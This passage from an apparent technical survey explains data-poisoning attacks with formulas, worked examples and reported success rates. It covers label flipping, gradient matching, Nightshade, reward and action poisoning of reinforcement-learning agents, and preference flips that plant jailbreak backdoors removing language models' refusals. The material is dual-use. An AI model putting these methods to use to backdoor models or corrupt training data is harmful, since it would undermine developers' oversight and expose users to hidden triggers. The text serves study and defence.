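The experiment compared four ways of choosing which 20 of 100 labels to flip. The first chose them at random, the second chose the records nearest the classifier's boundary, as a careless annotator might, and the third chose those furthest from it. The fourth was the paper's own optimised attack. The table gives the error rate on 800 correctly labelled test records.

| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
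|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes divided by a straight line, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Classes divided by a straight line, flexible boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Classes divided by a curve, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Classes divided by a curve, flexible boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

The records nearest the boundary are a poor choice for label flipping because flipping them adds little to the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Suppose two records both have the correct label +1, and the classifier outputs 0.2 for one and 3 for the other. Flipping the first record's label raises its loss from 0.8 to 1.2, which does little to push the boundary. Flipping the second record's label raises its loss from 0 to 4.

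A large loss is not enough, however. If the flipped records are scattered, the classifier can't fit them all and may do best to accept the errors. The most useful flips are ones that the original classifier gets badly wrong but that a different classifier could get right. The optimised attack therefore looks for the flips that minimise this difference:

(new classifier's loss on the flipped data) − (original classifier's loss on the flipped data)

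The attacker starts by giving every possible label flip a weight between 0 and 1. They train a classifier on the weighted data, then raise the weights of the flips that it fits much better than the original classifier did. They repeat these two steps, usually 5 to 10 times, and then make the flips with the highest weights. The chosen records tend to lie close together, so one shift of the decision boundary fits many of them.

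This method is a shortcut and may miss the worst possible set of flips. Xiao and colleagues tried to find that set by brute force for 20 flips among 300 records, which would have required checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month.

An attacker who flips enough labels can bring the error rate to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In tests on ten real data sets with 300 training records each, this took an average of 13% of labels for the optimised attack and 32% for random flips when the boundary was flexible. With a straight boundary, the averages were 26% and 42%. Flipping the furthest records took 27% with a straight boundary, and needed fewer flips than the optimised attack on four of the ten data sets.

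These training sets were tiny. With a flexible boundary, the share of labels that the optimised attack had to flip rose from 8% for 100 records to 13% for 300, or from 8 labels to about 38. Results from a few hundred records therefore probably make larger data sets look easier to poison than they are.

The two research teams later worked together on stronger attacks. With 500 training records and 20% of labels flipped, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues pushed the error rate close to 50% on most of their real data sets, while random flips hardly raised it to 30%. But the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and every training record. An annotator who sees only one batch of records would have to guess which flips would raise the error rate most.

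Protection against honest mistakes may not stop a malicious annotator. Xiao and colleagues tested a support vector machine designed to tolerate random labelling errors, and their optimised label flips still did great damage. A developer who knows that 5% of labels are usually wrong therefore can't assume that the same share of malicious labels would be equally harmless.

### Gradient matching

An attacker who can't change the labels can still change the inputs. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made small changes to training images so that a network would misclassify one chosen picture. In their example, the attacker wants the network to label a photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever", so the attacker alters some of the training photographs of Labradors, which keep their correct labels.

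If the attacker could add anything to the training data, the simplest method would be to insert the otter labeled "Labrador". Training would then reduce the loss on that false record. Gradient matching imitates this effect without including the record.

The gradient of a loss holds one number for each of the network's weights. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let g_t be the gradient for the otter with its false label, and let g_p be the sum of the gradients for the altered Labradors with their correct labels. The attacker changes the Labradors' pixels to minimise

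B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary widely during training.

The attack has five steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose some training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, and add a small random change to each.
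3. Shift, crop and mirror the altered images at random, as the victim probably will during training.
4. Calculate B and adjust the pixels to reduce it, cutting back any change that exceeds a set limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 250 times, start again from new random changes until there are eight attempts, and keep the one with the lowest B.

An example with two weights shows why this works. Suppose g_t is (3, 4) and g_p is (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, so B is 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, training on the false otter record would reduce the attacker's loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 0.25. Training on the Labradors reduces it by about 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) = 0.24, so the network moves almost as far towards the false answer without training on the otter.

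Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough and the gradient of the whole training loss stays less than 90 degrees from g_t, the attacker's loss keeps falling until it levels off. The attacker can't guarantee this alignment, because they match the gradients for only one set of weights and the victim's network passes through many others. But in the researchers' measurements, the alignment lasted throughout training on the poisoned data, while on clean data the gradients soon pointed away from the attacker's goal.

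Unlike feature collision, gradient matching takes all the network's weights into account, so it can work even when the victim trains every layer from scratch. In tests under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%.

In the table below, an attack counts as successful only if the network gives the target the attacker's chosen label.

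| Data and victim network | Images altered | Maximum change per pixel, out of 255 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, VGG11 | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, VGG11, with poisons designed on three architectures | 1% | 8 | 35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so 0.05% is about 640 pictures. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. But the researchers tested ten targets and trained one network for each, so the 80% represents eight successes.

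The attacker has to anticipate how the victim will process the images. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack always worked when the victim used the images unchanged, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim shifted and mirrored them. When the attacker included these changes in step 3, the success rate rose to 91%.

Poisons also have some effect on a system whose design the attacker doesn't know. The researchers altered 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet by up to 32 brightness levels, uploaded the dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers for customers, and trained five models. The false label was among the five most likely answers for all five models, but came first for only one.

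### Unlearnable examples

People can also alter their own pictures to stop others from training models on them. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that leaves a photograph looking normal but makes it useless for training a classifier. A person could apply it to a selfie before posting it.

An image changes a network's weights only if the network still has some error to correct on it. The method therefore adds faint noise that makes each image easy to classify. It alternates between training a network f for a few steps and adjusting the noise δ, both to minimise the loss L(f(x + δ), y) for an image x with label y. The noise can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Adversarial inputs instead use noise that raises the loss.

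The noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class. If every picture of a ship contains the same faint pattern, the network can learn to recognize the pattern instead of the ship, and then fail on ordinary photographs of ships, which lack the pattern. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, adding noise to every training image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 20% when each image had its own pattern and to 16% when each class shared one.

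The protection depends on how much of the data has the noise. The next table gives results for separate patterns.

| Training images with noise | Accuracy after training on all images | Accuracy after training on the clean ones alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | No clean images |

Unlearnable examples are a poor way to sabotage a model, because a clean fifth of the images is enough to train a fairly good one. They are better at making data less useful for training. Adding the 80% of images that contained noise to the clean 20% raised the network's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

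The method can also partly hide a person from a face-recognition system. Huang and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also held 10,525 others. The trained system recognised 16% of clean photographs of the 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. But when the researchers used the network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, it still did well on those 50 people, because it had learned how to compare faces by training on everyone else's photographs.

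### Nightshade

Nightshade is a more aggressive tool, designed to make a picture damage any image generator that trains on it, so that developers have a reason to avoid such pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the tool on models that generate images from written prompts.

These models train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but few of the captions mention any one subject. In a collection of 600 million, the researchers found "dragon" in 0.049% of captions and "fantasy" in 0.040%. An attacker who wants to corrupt the word "dragon" only has to outweigh the pictures related to dragons.

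Suppose an attacker wants a model to produce cats when prompted for dogs. A crude method is posting pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This worked more than 90% of the time with 1,000 pictures, but software that compares pictures with captions could remove them. Nightshade starts with real photographs of dogs with captions clearly about dogs. It uses an image generator to make typical pictures of a cat, then changes each dog photograph slightly until a model's internal features for it resemble those of a generated cat. To a person, the photograph still shows a dog and matches its caption.

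Nightshade disguises its pictures in much the same way as feature collision does. Its extra strength comes from consistency, since its pictures all push the weights towards the same standard image of a cat. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

Shan and colleagues measured success as the share of generated images that a classifier assigned to the wrong subject. With 50 altered pictures, the rate was 70–80%, and with 200 it was above 84%. Clean models produced the wrong subject less than 8% of the time. Many of the "correct" images from poisoned models were also unusable, such as a dog with six legs. The damage spread to related subjects, so that poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for dragons. After 250 separate attacks, one model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

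Three of the four models in these tests had already finished their main training, and the researchers poisoned an update of only 100,000 pictures, so 100 altered pictures made up about 0.1% of the new data. For a model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the same subject, and averaged 2% of that number. The 600 million captioned pictures include about 624,000 related to dragons. If the 2% figure held at that scale, an attack on that subject would need about 12,500 altered pictures.

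More clean data makes a Nightshade attack harder because "dragon" is an ordinary word that appears with many clean pictures. The backdoors in language models differ in that their triggers did not appear in the clean text.

The experiments were also a form of injection, because the researchers added altered pictures to an otherwise clean collection. An artist who alters a picture that a crawler would have collected anyway is instead modifying the data. This should help the artist slightly, because it also removes a clean picture from the collection.

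### How long the protection lasts

Someone who posts a picture with added noise can't change the copies that others have downloaded. A developer can wait years and then try any cleaning or training method available by then, so the owner needs the noise to work against future methods as well as present ones.

Unlearnable examples soon ran into this problem. Huang and colleagues found that common ways of varying images during training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as much as 58.5%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise its loss, restored it to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes this to the original noise keeping the loss low only for the picture as posted. Adversarial training alters the picture, which raises the loss again and gives the network something to learn. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after such alterations,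 but its users remain exposed to methods that the noise was not designed for.

Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade transfers well between models and withstands a range of defences against poisoning. They tested it against the models and defences of 2023, so their results are weak evidence that a picture altered then will affect a model trained in 2026, especially if the model's developer has built a filter for Nightshade.

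### Sabotage or self-defence

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as self-defence for artists. Artists can join opt-out lists or tell crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore both, and artists have no way to check. Pictures that damage any model trained on them give developers a reason to comply. On this view, developers who respect an artist's refusal are not harmed, because they never collect the pictures.

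The argument for calling Nightshade sabotage is based on who it harms. It changes the base model for all users, including people who had no part in collecting the pictures. Its effects also spread beyond the artist's own work to whole subjects. A developer may also collect an altered picture in good faith if somebody else has reposted it on a site that permits crawling.

Unlearnable examples largely avoid this objection because they only prevent the model from learning from the owner's data, and the rest of the model works about as well as if the pictures had never been there. The objection does apply to Nightshade, which has to harm the developer in some way to work as a deterrent. The self-defence argument is strongest when a developer has knowingly ignored a refusal, but the altered pictures have the same effect on a developer who has not.

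For someone assessing a training run, Nightshade counts as poisoning regardless of the artist's motive, because the altered pictures are meant to change what the model learns. Respecting opt-outs is an easy way to avoid many of these pictures, though it won't exclude reposted copies.

### What modification gains and risks

The results for unlearnable examples show how much an attacker can gain by removing clean data. Adding noise to every CIFAR-10 image ruined the classifier. Injecting the same noisy images into an intact data set would have done almost nothing, because injection leaves the originals in place and the classifier could still learn from them.

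Modification can also pass checks for unexpected additions, which would reveal injection, because the data set keeps the same number of records from the same sources. If the attacker changes only the inputs, the number of records in each class also stays the same.

The main risk to the attacker is that somebody has kept an untouched copy of the data. Comparing the two versions, or their hashes, reveals every altered record. A second annotator can also find flipped labels without an earlier copy. If 20% of labels are false, a careful check of 20 random records has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. The same check would miss poisoning by gradient matching, which leaves the labels correct.

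Comparing the training data with the developer's copy reveals altered data only if the copy is older than the change. If an annotator gives a false label from the start, no correct version exists until someone relabels the record. If an artist alters a picture before posting it, the only unaltered copy may be on the artist's computer.

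## How altered experience, rewards and preferences mislead an agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from records of the form (s, a, r, s′), and an attacker who can edit them can falsify any of the four parts:

- Editing the state, s, changes what the agent seems to have observed. Most backdoor attacks add their trigger here.
- Editing the action, a, gives the wrong choice the credit or blame for what happened next.
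- Editing the reward, r, makes an outcome look better or worse than it was.
- Editing the next state, s′, makes an action seem to lead somewhere it did not, so the learner estimates false transition probabilities.

All of these edits are data modification, because the environment stays as it was. Unlike a false label in a classifier's training data, a false record about one state can also change what an agent does in earlier states, because the agent judges an action partly by the states it leads to.

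### How one false reward spreads

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. Behzadan and Munir give the rule that one such algorithm, Q-learning, applies repeatedly to its records:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the value of the best action a′ in the next state, discounted by γ.

Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C in that order. In A, it can leave with a reward of 5 or go on to B. From B it can only go on to C, and from C it can only go on to the end. Going on never pays anything, so the agent should leave. An attacker now changes the stored reward for the last step from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.9, and each pass through the data using the values from the pass before, the estimates change like this:

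| Pass | Going on from C | Going on from B | Going on from A | Best choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leave, for 5 |
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | Leave, for 5 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 0 | Leave, for 5 |
| Third | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | Go on, for 8.1 |

The agent now makes the wrong choice in state A, although every record about A is true. A developer who inspected only those records would find nothing wrong.

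The more steps away a false reward is, the larger it has to be. To outweigh the 5 in A, a false reward in C has to exceed 5/0.81, or about 6.17, whereas one for the step from A to B only has to exceed 5. Unaltered records also dilute false rewards. If the buffer holds 100 records of the last step and the learner averages them, changing one reward to 10 raises the average by only 0.1. The attacker would have to change 62 of them to 10, or give a single record a reward of more than 617.

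### The smallest change that teaches a chosen policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out how to change an agent's policy with the smallest possible changes to its stored rewards. The agent learns from a fixed batch of records. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ by counting and each reward R̂(s, a) by averaging, then calculates the best policy for the estimated environment.

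The attacker picks a target policy π† and looks for altered rewards r that are as close as possible to the original rewards r⁰:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

- R̂(s, a) = the average altered reward for action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

The first condition describes how the victim estimates rewards. The second gives the value of each action if the agent follows the target policy afterwards, and the third makes the target action the best in every state by at least ε. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues measured the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer, as it can when searching for the most damaging record to use against a support vector machine.

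An attacker who can set every reward can teach this kind of learner any target policy. The attacker can assign a value of ε to each target action and 0 to every other action, then work backwards to the rewards that produce those values. These are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest, or 0.1 and −0.9 if γ is 0.9 and ε is 1. Other solutions usually require smaller changes to the rewards.

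In the simplest test, an agent earned 1 for staying where it was and 0 for moving to the other of two states. The smallest successful attack swapped the two rewards, so that, counting future rewards, moving was worth 10 and staying was worth 9. A second test used 400 records from a simulated vehicle meant to stop at a particular point. The altered rewards made it stop close to a different point. The change measured 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, so a typical reward of about 5.6 moved by only about 0.04, too little to notice by reading the records.

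The attacker in these tests knew every record and exactly how the victim would process the data, and neither victim used a neural network. The total tampering also tends to grow with the size of the data set, because the attacker has to shift averages. But the change to each reward doesn't have to grow, so the false rewards don't stand out more in a larger data set.

### Three backdoors for game-playing agents

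The attacks above change an agent's ordinary behaviour, whereas an attacker who only wants a backdoor can leave most of the data alone.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted the first backdoors in agents that use neural networks to choose their actions. The agents played six Atari video games, and the trigger was a small square in a corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the square before the agent saw the screen, and set the reward to +1 if the agent took a target action and −1 if it did anything else. A "strong" attacker could also override the agent's choice, forcing the target action half the time and a different action the other half.

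The attacker altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million observations, or 0.025%. When the trigger was on screen, the trained agents took the target action 99–100% of the time. In the game Breakout, an agent poisoned by the weaker attacker lost a life after 26 screens on average when the trigger was present, compared with 723 for a clean agent. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent played as well as the clean one.

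In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) identified a weakness in fixed rewards. Suppose the attacker gives the agent +1 for taking the target action when the trigger appears and −1 for ignoring the trigger. If the target action ends the game, obeying the trigger earns 1 in total. If ignoring it lets the agent earn 1 on every later step, those later rewards are worth 9 now when γ is 0.9, for a total of 9 − 1 = 8. The agent therefore ignores the trigger.

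Their attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates a separate reward for each altered record:

r = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s′)

V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from the next state. Subtracting it from the reward cancels the effect of later rewards. In the example, ignoring the trigger now brings a reward of −9 and later rewards worth 9, for a total of 0, while the target action brings a total of 1. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the previous step so that the false rewards don't affect the agent's behaviour when the trigger is absent.

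SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all six environments tested, which included simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. The weaker version of TrojDRL succeeded between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time. Agents poisoned with SleeperNets earned at least 96.5% as much as clean ones. Once the backdoor was working, the attacker could stop poisoning and resume only when the success rate fell, which lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

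However, a reward of −9 looks suspicious in a game whose rewards run from 0 to 1. In Q\*bert, which has that range, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A developer can catch these by flagging any reward outside the normal range, and many training programs already limit rewards to a fixed range.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, got around this check by falsifying the recorded action. Their attack, Q-Incept, searches a finished episode for steps where the agent's action worked out unusually well. At those steps, it adds the trigger to the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. If a driving agent sensibly went straight, the record might now show that it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. In the earlier example, the target action would seem to lead to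 the future worth 9. A bonus of 1, which is within the normal range, would raise its value to 10, compared with 9 for the alternative.

Q-Incept also adds the trigger to steps that went badly but leaves their actions unchanged, so that ignoring the trigger looks like a mistake.

The next table compares the three attacks when each had to keep rewards within the normal range. The success rate is the probability that the agent took the target action when the trigger was present, averaged over five training runs.

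| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

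Relabelling the actions made most of the difference. Without it, Q-Incept succeeded less than 5% of the time in the network-defence task.

An attack's success also depends on the environment. An agent playing Breakout is easy to poison because the target action was to do nothing, and a player can often stand still for several steps without losing. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game. The motorway task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish an agent for ignoring the trigger. A developer who tests a defence only on Breakout could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about it. Limiting rewards to their normal range would not have stopped any of these attacks on Breakout.

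### Attacks during and after each interaction

TrojDRL works while the agent is interacting with its environment. The attacker sees the current state and has to decide at once whether to add the trigger, without knowing how the episode will turn out. In SleeperNets and Q-Incept, the attacker waits until the episode is over and edits the records before the agent learns from them. The attacker can then see which actions led to high rewards, and Q-Incept depends on that information.

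To edit finished episodes, an attacker needs access to read and change the records inside the system that trains the agent. How long the attacker needs that access depends on the training algorithm. A false record in a replay buffer can keep doing harm after the attacker has left. The agents in the SleeperNets and Q-Incept experiments used proximal policy optimisation, which learns from recent episodes and then discards them, so an attacker has to keep supplying new false records.

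The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. When TrojDRL's strong attacker forces an action, the game responds to that action. Q-Incept changes the recorded action after the game has responded, so the game's own log would show the car going straight while the training record showed it turning right.

The weaker version of TrojDRL is environment manipulation if the game itself draws the square and gives the false reward, which is the case Kiourti and colleagues had in mind. It is data modification if the attacker intercepts and changes the signals from an unaltered game.

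### Subtle changes to what an agent sees

An attacker can also plant unwanted behaviour without changing rewards or actions. *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) attacked agents playing Atari games by adapting gradient matching, the method that made a classifier mistake an otter for a Labrador. The attack altered some of the screens the agent learned from so that ordinary training would also push it towards the attacker's chosen action. No colour value changed by more than 8 levels out of 255.

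In one test on the game Breakout, researchers altered 5% of the training data to make the agent misbehave whenever a translucent watermark covered part of the screen. The poisoned agents chose the attacker's action with a probability of 97–99.5% when the watermark appeared, and their ordinary play got only slightly worse.

A second test targeted one moment in Seaquest, a harder game with 18 possible actions. At that moment, clean agents usually moved up and to the right while firing. The researchers tried to induce four other actions, and under the stronger version of the attack, agents chose them with probabilities between 66% and 93%. But three of the four groups of poisoned agents scored about half as much as clean ones over the whole game. The exception was the group taught to move up and to the right without firing, which is close to what clean agents do.

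The changes are hard to see, but the attacker needs a lot of information to make them. Foley and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the agent's weights throughout training, because the right changes depend on the current weights. When they calculated the changes using a different agent, the attack failed for all four target actions in Breakout, even when they altered every training screen. An outsider who can alter screens but can't read the agent's weights would probably fail too.

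### What happens when an annotator swaps a preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between two answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the scores of two answers, y and z, to the same prompt into a probability that a person will prefer y:

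P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the reward model gives y a score of 2 and z a score of 1, the difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that y is preferred. Training on an honest preference for y widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If a dishonest annotator picks z instead, training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73. Because the two gradients have opposite signs, swapping the preference changes the gradient by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, whatever the two scores are.

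The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a swapped preference can affect answers that no annotator saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used for Olmo 3, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In theory, both methods lead to the same best policy, so swapped preferences can mislead either one.

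In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used swapped preferences to plant a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to them and always prefers the more harmful answer. They simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the roughly 42,500 pairs in a public Anthropic data set and swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

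Altering just 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. With 4% altered, accuracy fell to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy held up even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have caught the problem.

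In models with up to 13 billion parameters, corrupting the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100. Rando and Tramèr explain that the attacker loses control in the second stage, when the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The language model learns the backdoor only if it happens to produce harmful answers and receives a high reward for them. Less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder.

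They also let the attacker choose the pairs with the biggest difference in harmfulness, but this worked hardly any better on the reward model than choosing pairs at random. A careless-looking annotator who knows nothing about the rest of the data can therefore do almost as much damage to the reward model as one who has seen all of it.

### Choosing which preferences to flip

Selection seems to matter more when the attacker has no trigger and wants to change the model's general preferences. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the safety of reward models, cites a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. They chose the labels by calculating each one's effect on training or by ranking the pairs by distance. *SAFER* also cites a study by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted backdoors through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, a tenth of the share Rando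 and Tramèr needed. This may be because DPO has no second stage in which the backdoor can get lost, although the experiments differed in other ways.

A more recent study explains what makes a flip useful. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified language model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that flipping a pair shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount:

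shift = β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

Here β is a setting of the training method. The shift doesn't depend on the model's current weights, for the same reason that the force in the earlier example always changed by 1. The attacker can therefore calculate every shift in advance.

To make the model settle on a target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts exactly cancel the honest data's pull away from that policy. Each shift has length at most 2β, so cancelling a pull of size g takes at least g/(2β) flips. For example, if β = 0.1 and g = 60, the attacker needs at least 300 flips.

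The pull is a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the data with similar pairs roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour should therefore expect to have to alter a certain share of the data, unlike one who plants a backdoor. Yang and colleagues report that the same is true of injection, citing a proof in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) that the number of false pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the data set.

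Unlike injection, flipping limits the attacker to pairs that already exist. Sometimes no combination of flips produces the target policy, and when one does, finding the smallest such combination is computationally hard. Yang and colleagues developed two methods for finding good combinations and a test that can sometimes prove that no attack with a given number of flips will work. Real language models learn their own features, so the shift from each flip changes during training. The result is therefore best read as an explanation of why some flips matter more than others, but developers can't use the formula to calculate how many flips a real model would withstand.

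An attacker who can add preference pairs has more freedom. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied injected preferences and found that looking for suspicious pairs was ineffective. In its experiments, the preferred answers were also used to fine-tune the language model, so each false pair could mislead both that model and the reward model. Training the two models on separate data reduced the attack's effect.

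Attackers can also exploit correct rewards. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues poisoned models trained with an automatic checker, without altering the checker or its scores. They added 200 tasks, about 2% of the training set, that each combined a checkable problem with a harmful request. A model that refused the request also failed to solve the problem, so it lost the reward. After poisoned training on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 67.1% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 15.6% after training on clean tasks. This is data injection, though the added records are also tasks that the agent learns from. Comparing the rewards with the checker's log would not reveal the attack, because every score is correct.

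### Who could change these records

The backdoors with the highest success rates need the least plausible access. *SleeperNets* assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer that trains the agent, and argues that attacks during and after each episode need the same access. A later paper, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), argues that the access differs. Editing a replay buffer often requires malware that can reach the training computer's memory, according to the paper, whereas a simulator's developer can interfere during an episode without breaking in.

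An intruder who can alter an agent's experience during training could often change the training code or the finished weights instead. But a code review would not reveal altered experience, and further training would not simply overwrite the change, as it might overwrite an edit to the weights. These attacks are most realistic when the attacker already runs the training, as a dishonest cloud provider or contractor would.

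MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robotics simulators, receive actions and return states, while the developer's own code calculates the rewards. Someone who tampers with such a simulator therefore cannot see or change the rewards directly. This rules out the TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept attacks, but not the newer Daze attack, which changes how the simulator responds to actions.

Stored data are easier for an attacker to reach than data in memory. A company that trains a robot from recorded experience may keep the files for months, copy them between teams or buy them from a supplier. Anyone who handles the files could apply Ma and colleagues' method, and would need to do so only once. The developer can make this much harder by saving a hash of each file when it is recorded, unless the attacker is the one recording it.

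Human feedback is the most exposed because annotators need write access to do their job. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that their honest mistakes can also bias a model, so a few odd preferences from one person are not evidence of an attack. The harm one dishonest annotator could do depends on how the developer divides the work. If 20 people share it equally, each supplies 5% of the preferences, which is about what Rando and Tramèr needed to plant their backdoor. With 1,000 people, each supplies 0.1%, and about 50 would have to agree on a trigger.

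## Environment manipulation in reinforcement learning

An attacker who controls the world an agent trains in can mislead it without touching its records. Suppose a delivery agent chooses between two routes. The action "safe" leads to a final state worth 10 with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise to one worth 0. The action "risky" leads to the good state with a probability of only 0.5. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the actions have these values:

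- safe: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1
- risky: 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5

The agent should choose "safe". An attacker who wants it to prefer "risky" by 0.5 can cut the value of "safe" from 8.1 to 4.0. The attacker can either attach a reward of −4.1 to "safe" or lower its chance of a good outcome from 0.9 to 4/9, because 0.9 × 4/9 × 10 = 4.

An attacker who can access only a log of past trips has to bring its success rate to the same 4/9. If the log holds 1,000 safe trips, 900 of them successful, the attacker can change 456 successes to failures, leaving 444 successes, or add 1,025 invented failures, giving 900 successes in 2,025 trips, which is exactly 4/9.

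| Strategy | Edits for a log of 1,000 safe trips | Edits for a log of 10,000 safe trips |
|---|---|---|
| Environment manipulation | One number in the simulator | One number in the simulator |
| Modification | 456 records | 4,556 records |
| Injection | 1,025 records | 10,250 records |

The small edit to the simulator has a large effect. Because the false probability applies to every safe trip, a developer who expected nine in ten to succeed would soon notice that fewer than five did. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to find the least conspicuous change that still teaches the wrong policy.

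### Finding the cheapest change

Ma and colleagues had already solved this problem for stored rewards. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, extended it to transition probabilities. They argue that transitions may be the more natural target in some applications. In stock management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and in a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far.

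Their first version changed either the rewards or the transitions. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), allows both at once. The attacker knows the true environment M but not the agent's learning algorithm. Given a target policy π†, the attacker looks for an altered environment M̂ in which π† beats every other policy by a margin ε:

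score(π†, M̂) ≥ score(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π

The score is the average reward per step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily if rewards are discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the score equals the discounted return divided by 100. A larger margin gives a stronger guarantee that a learning agent will rarely deviate from the target policy, but it requires bigger changes to the environment.

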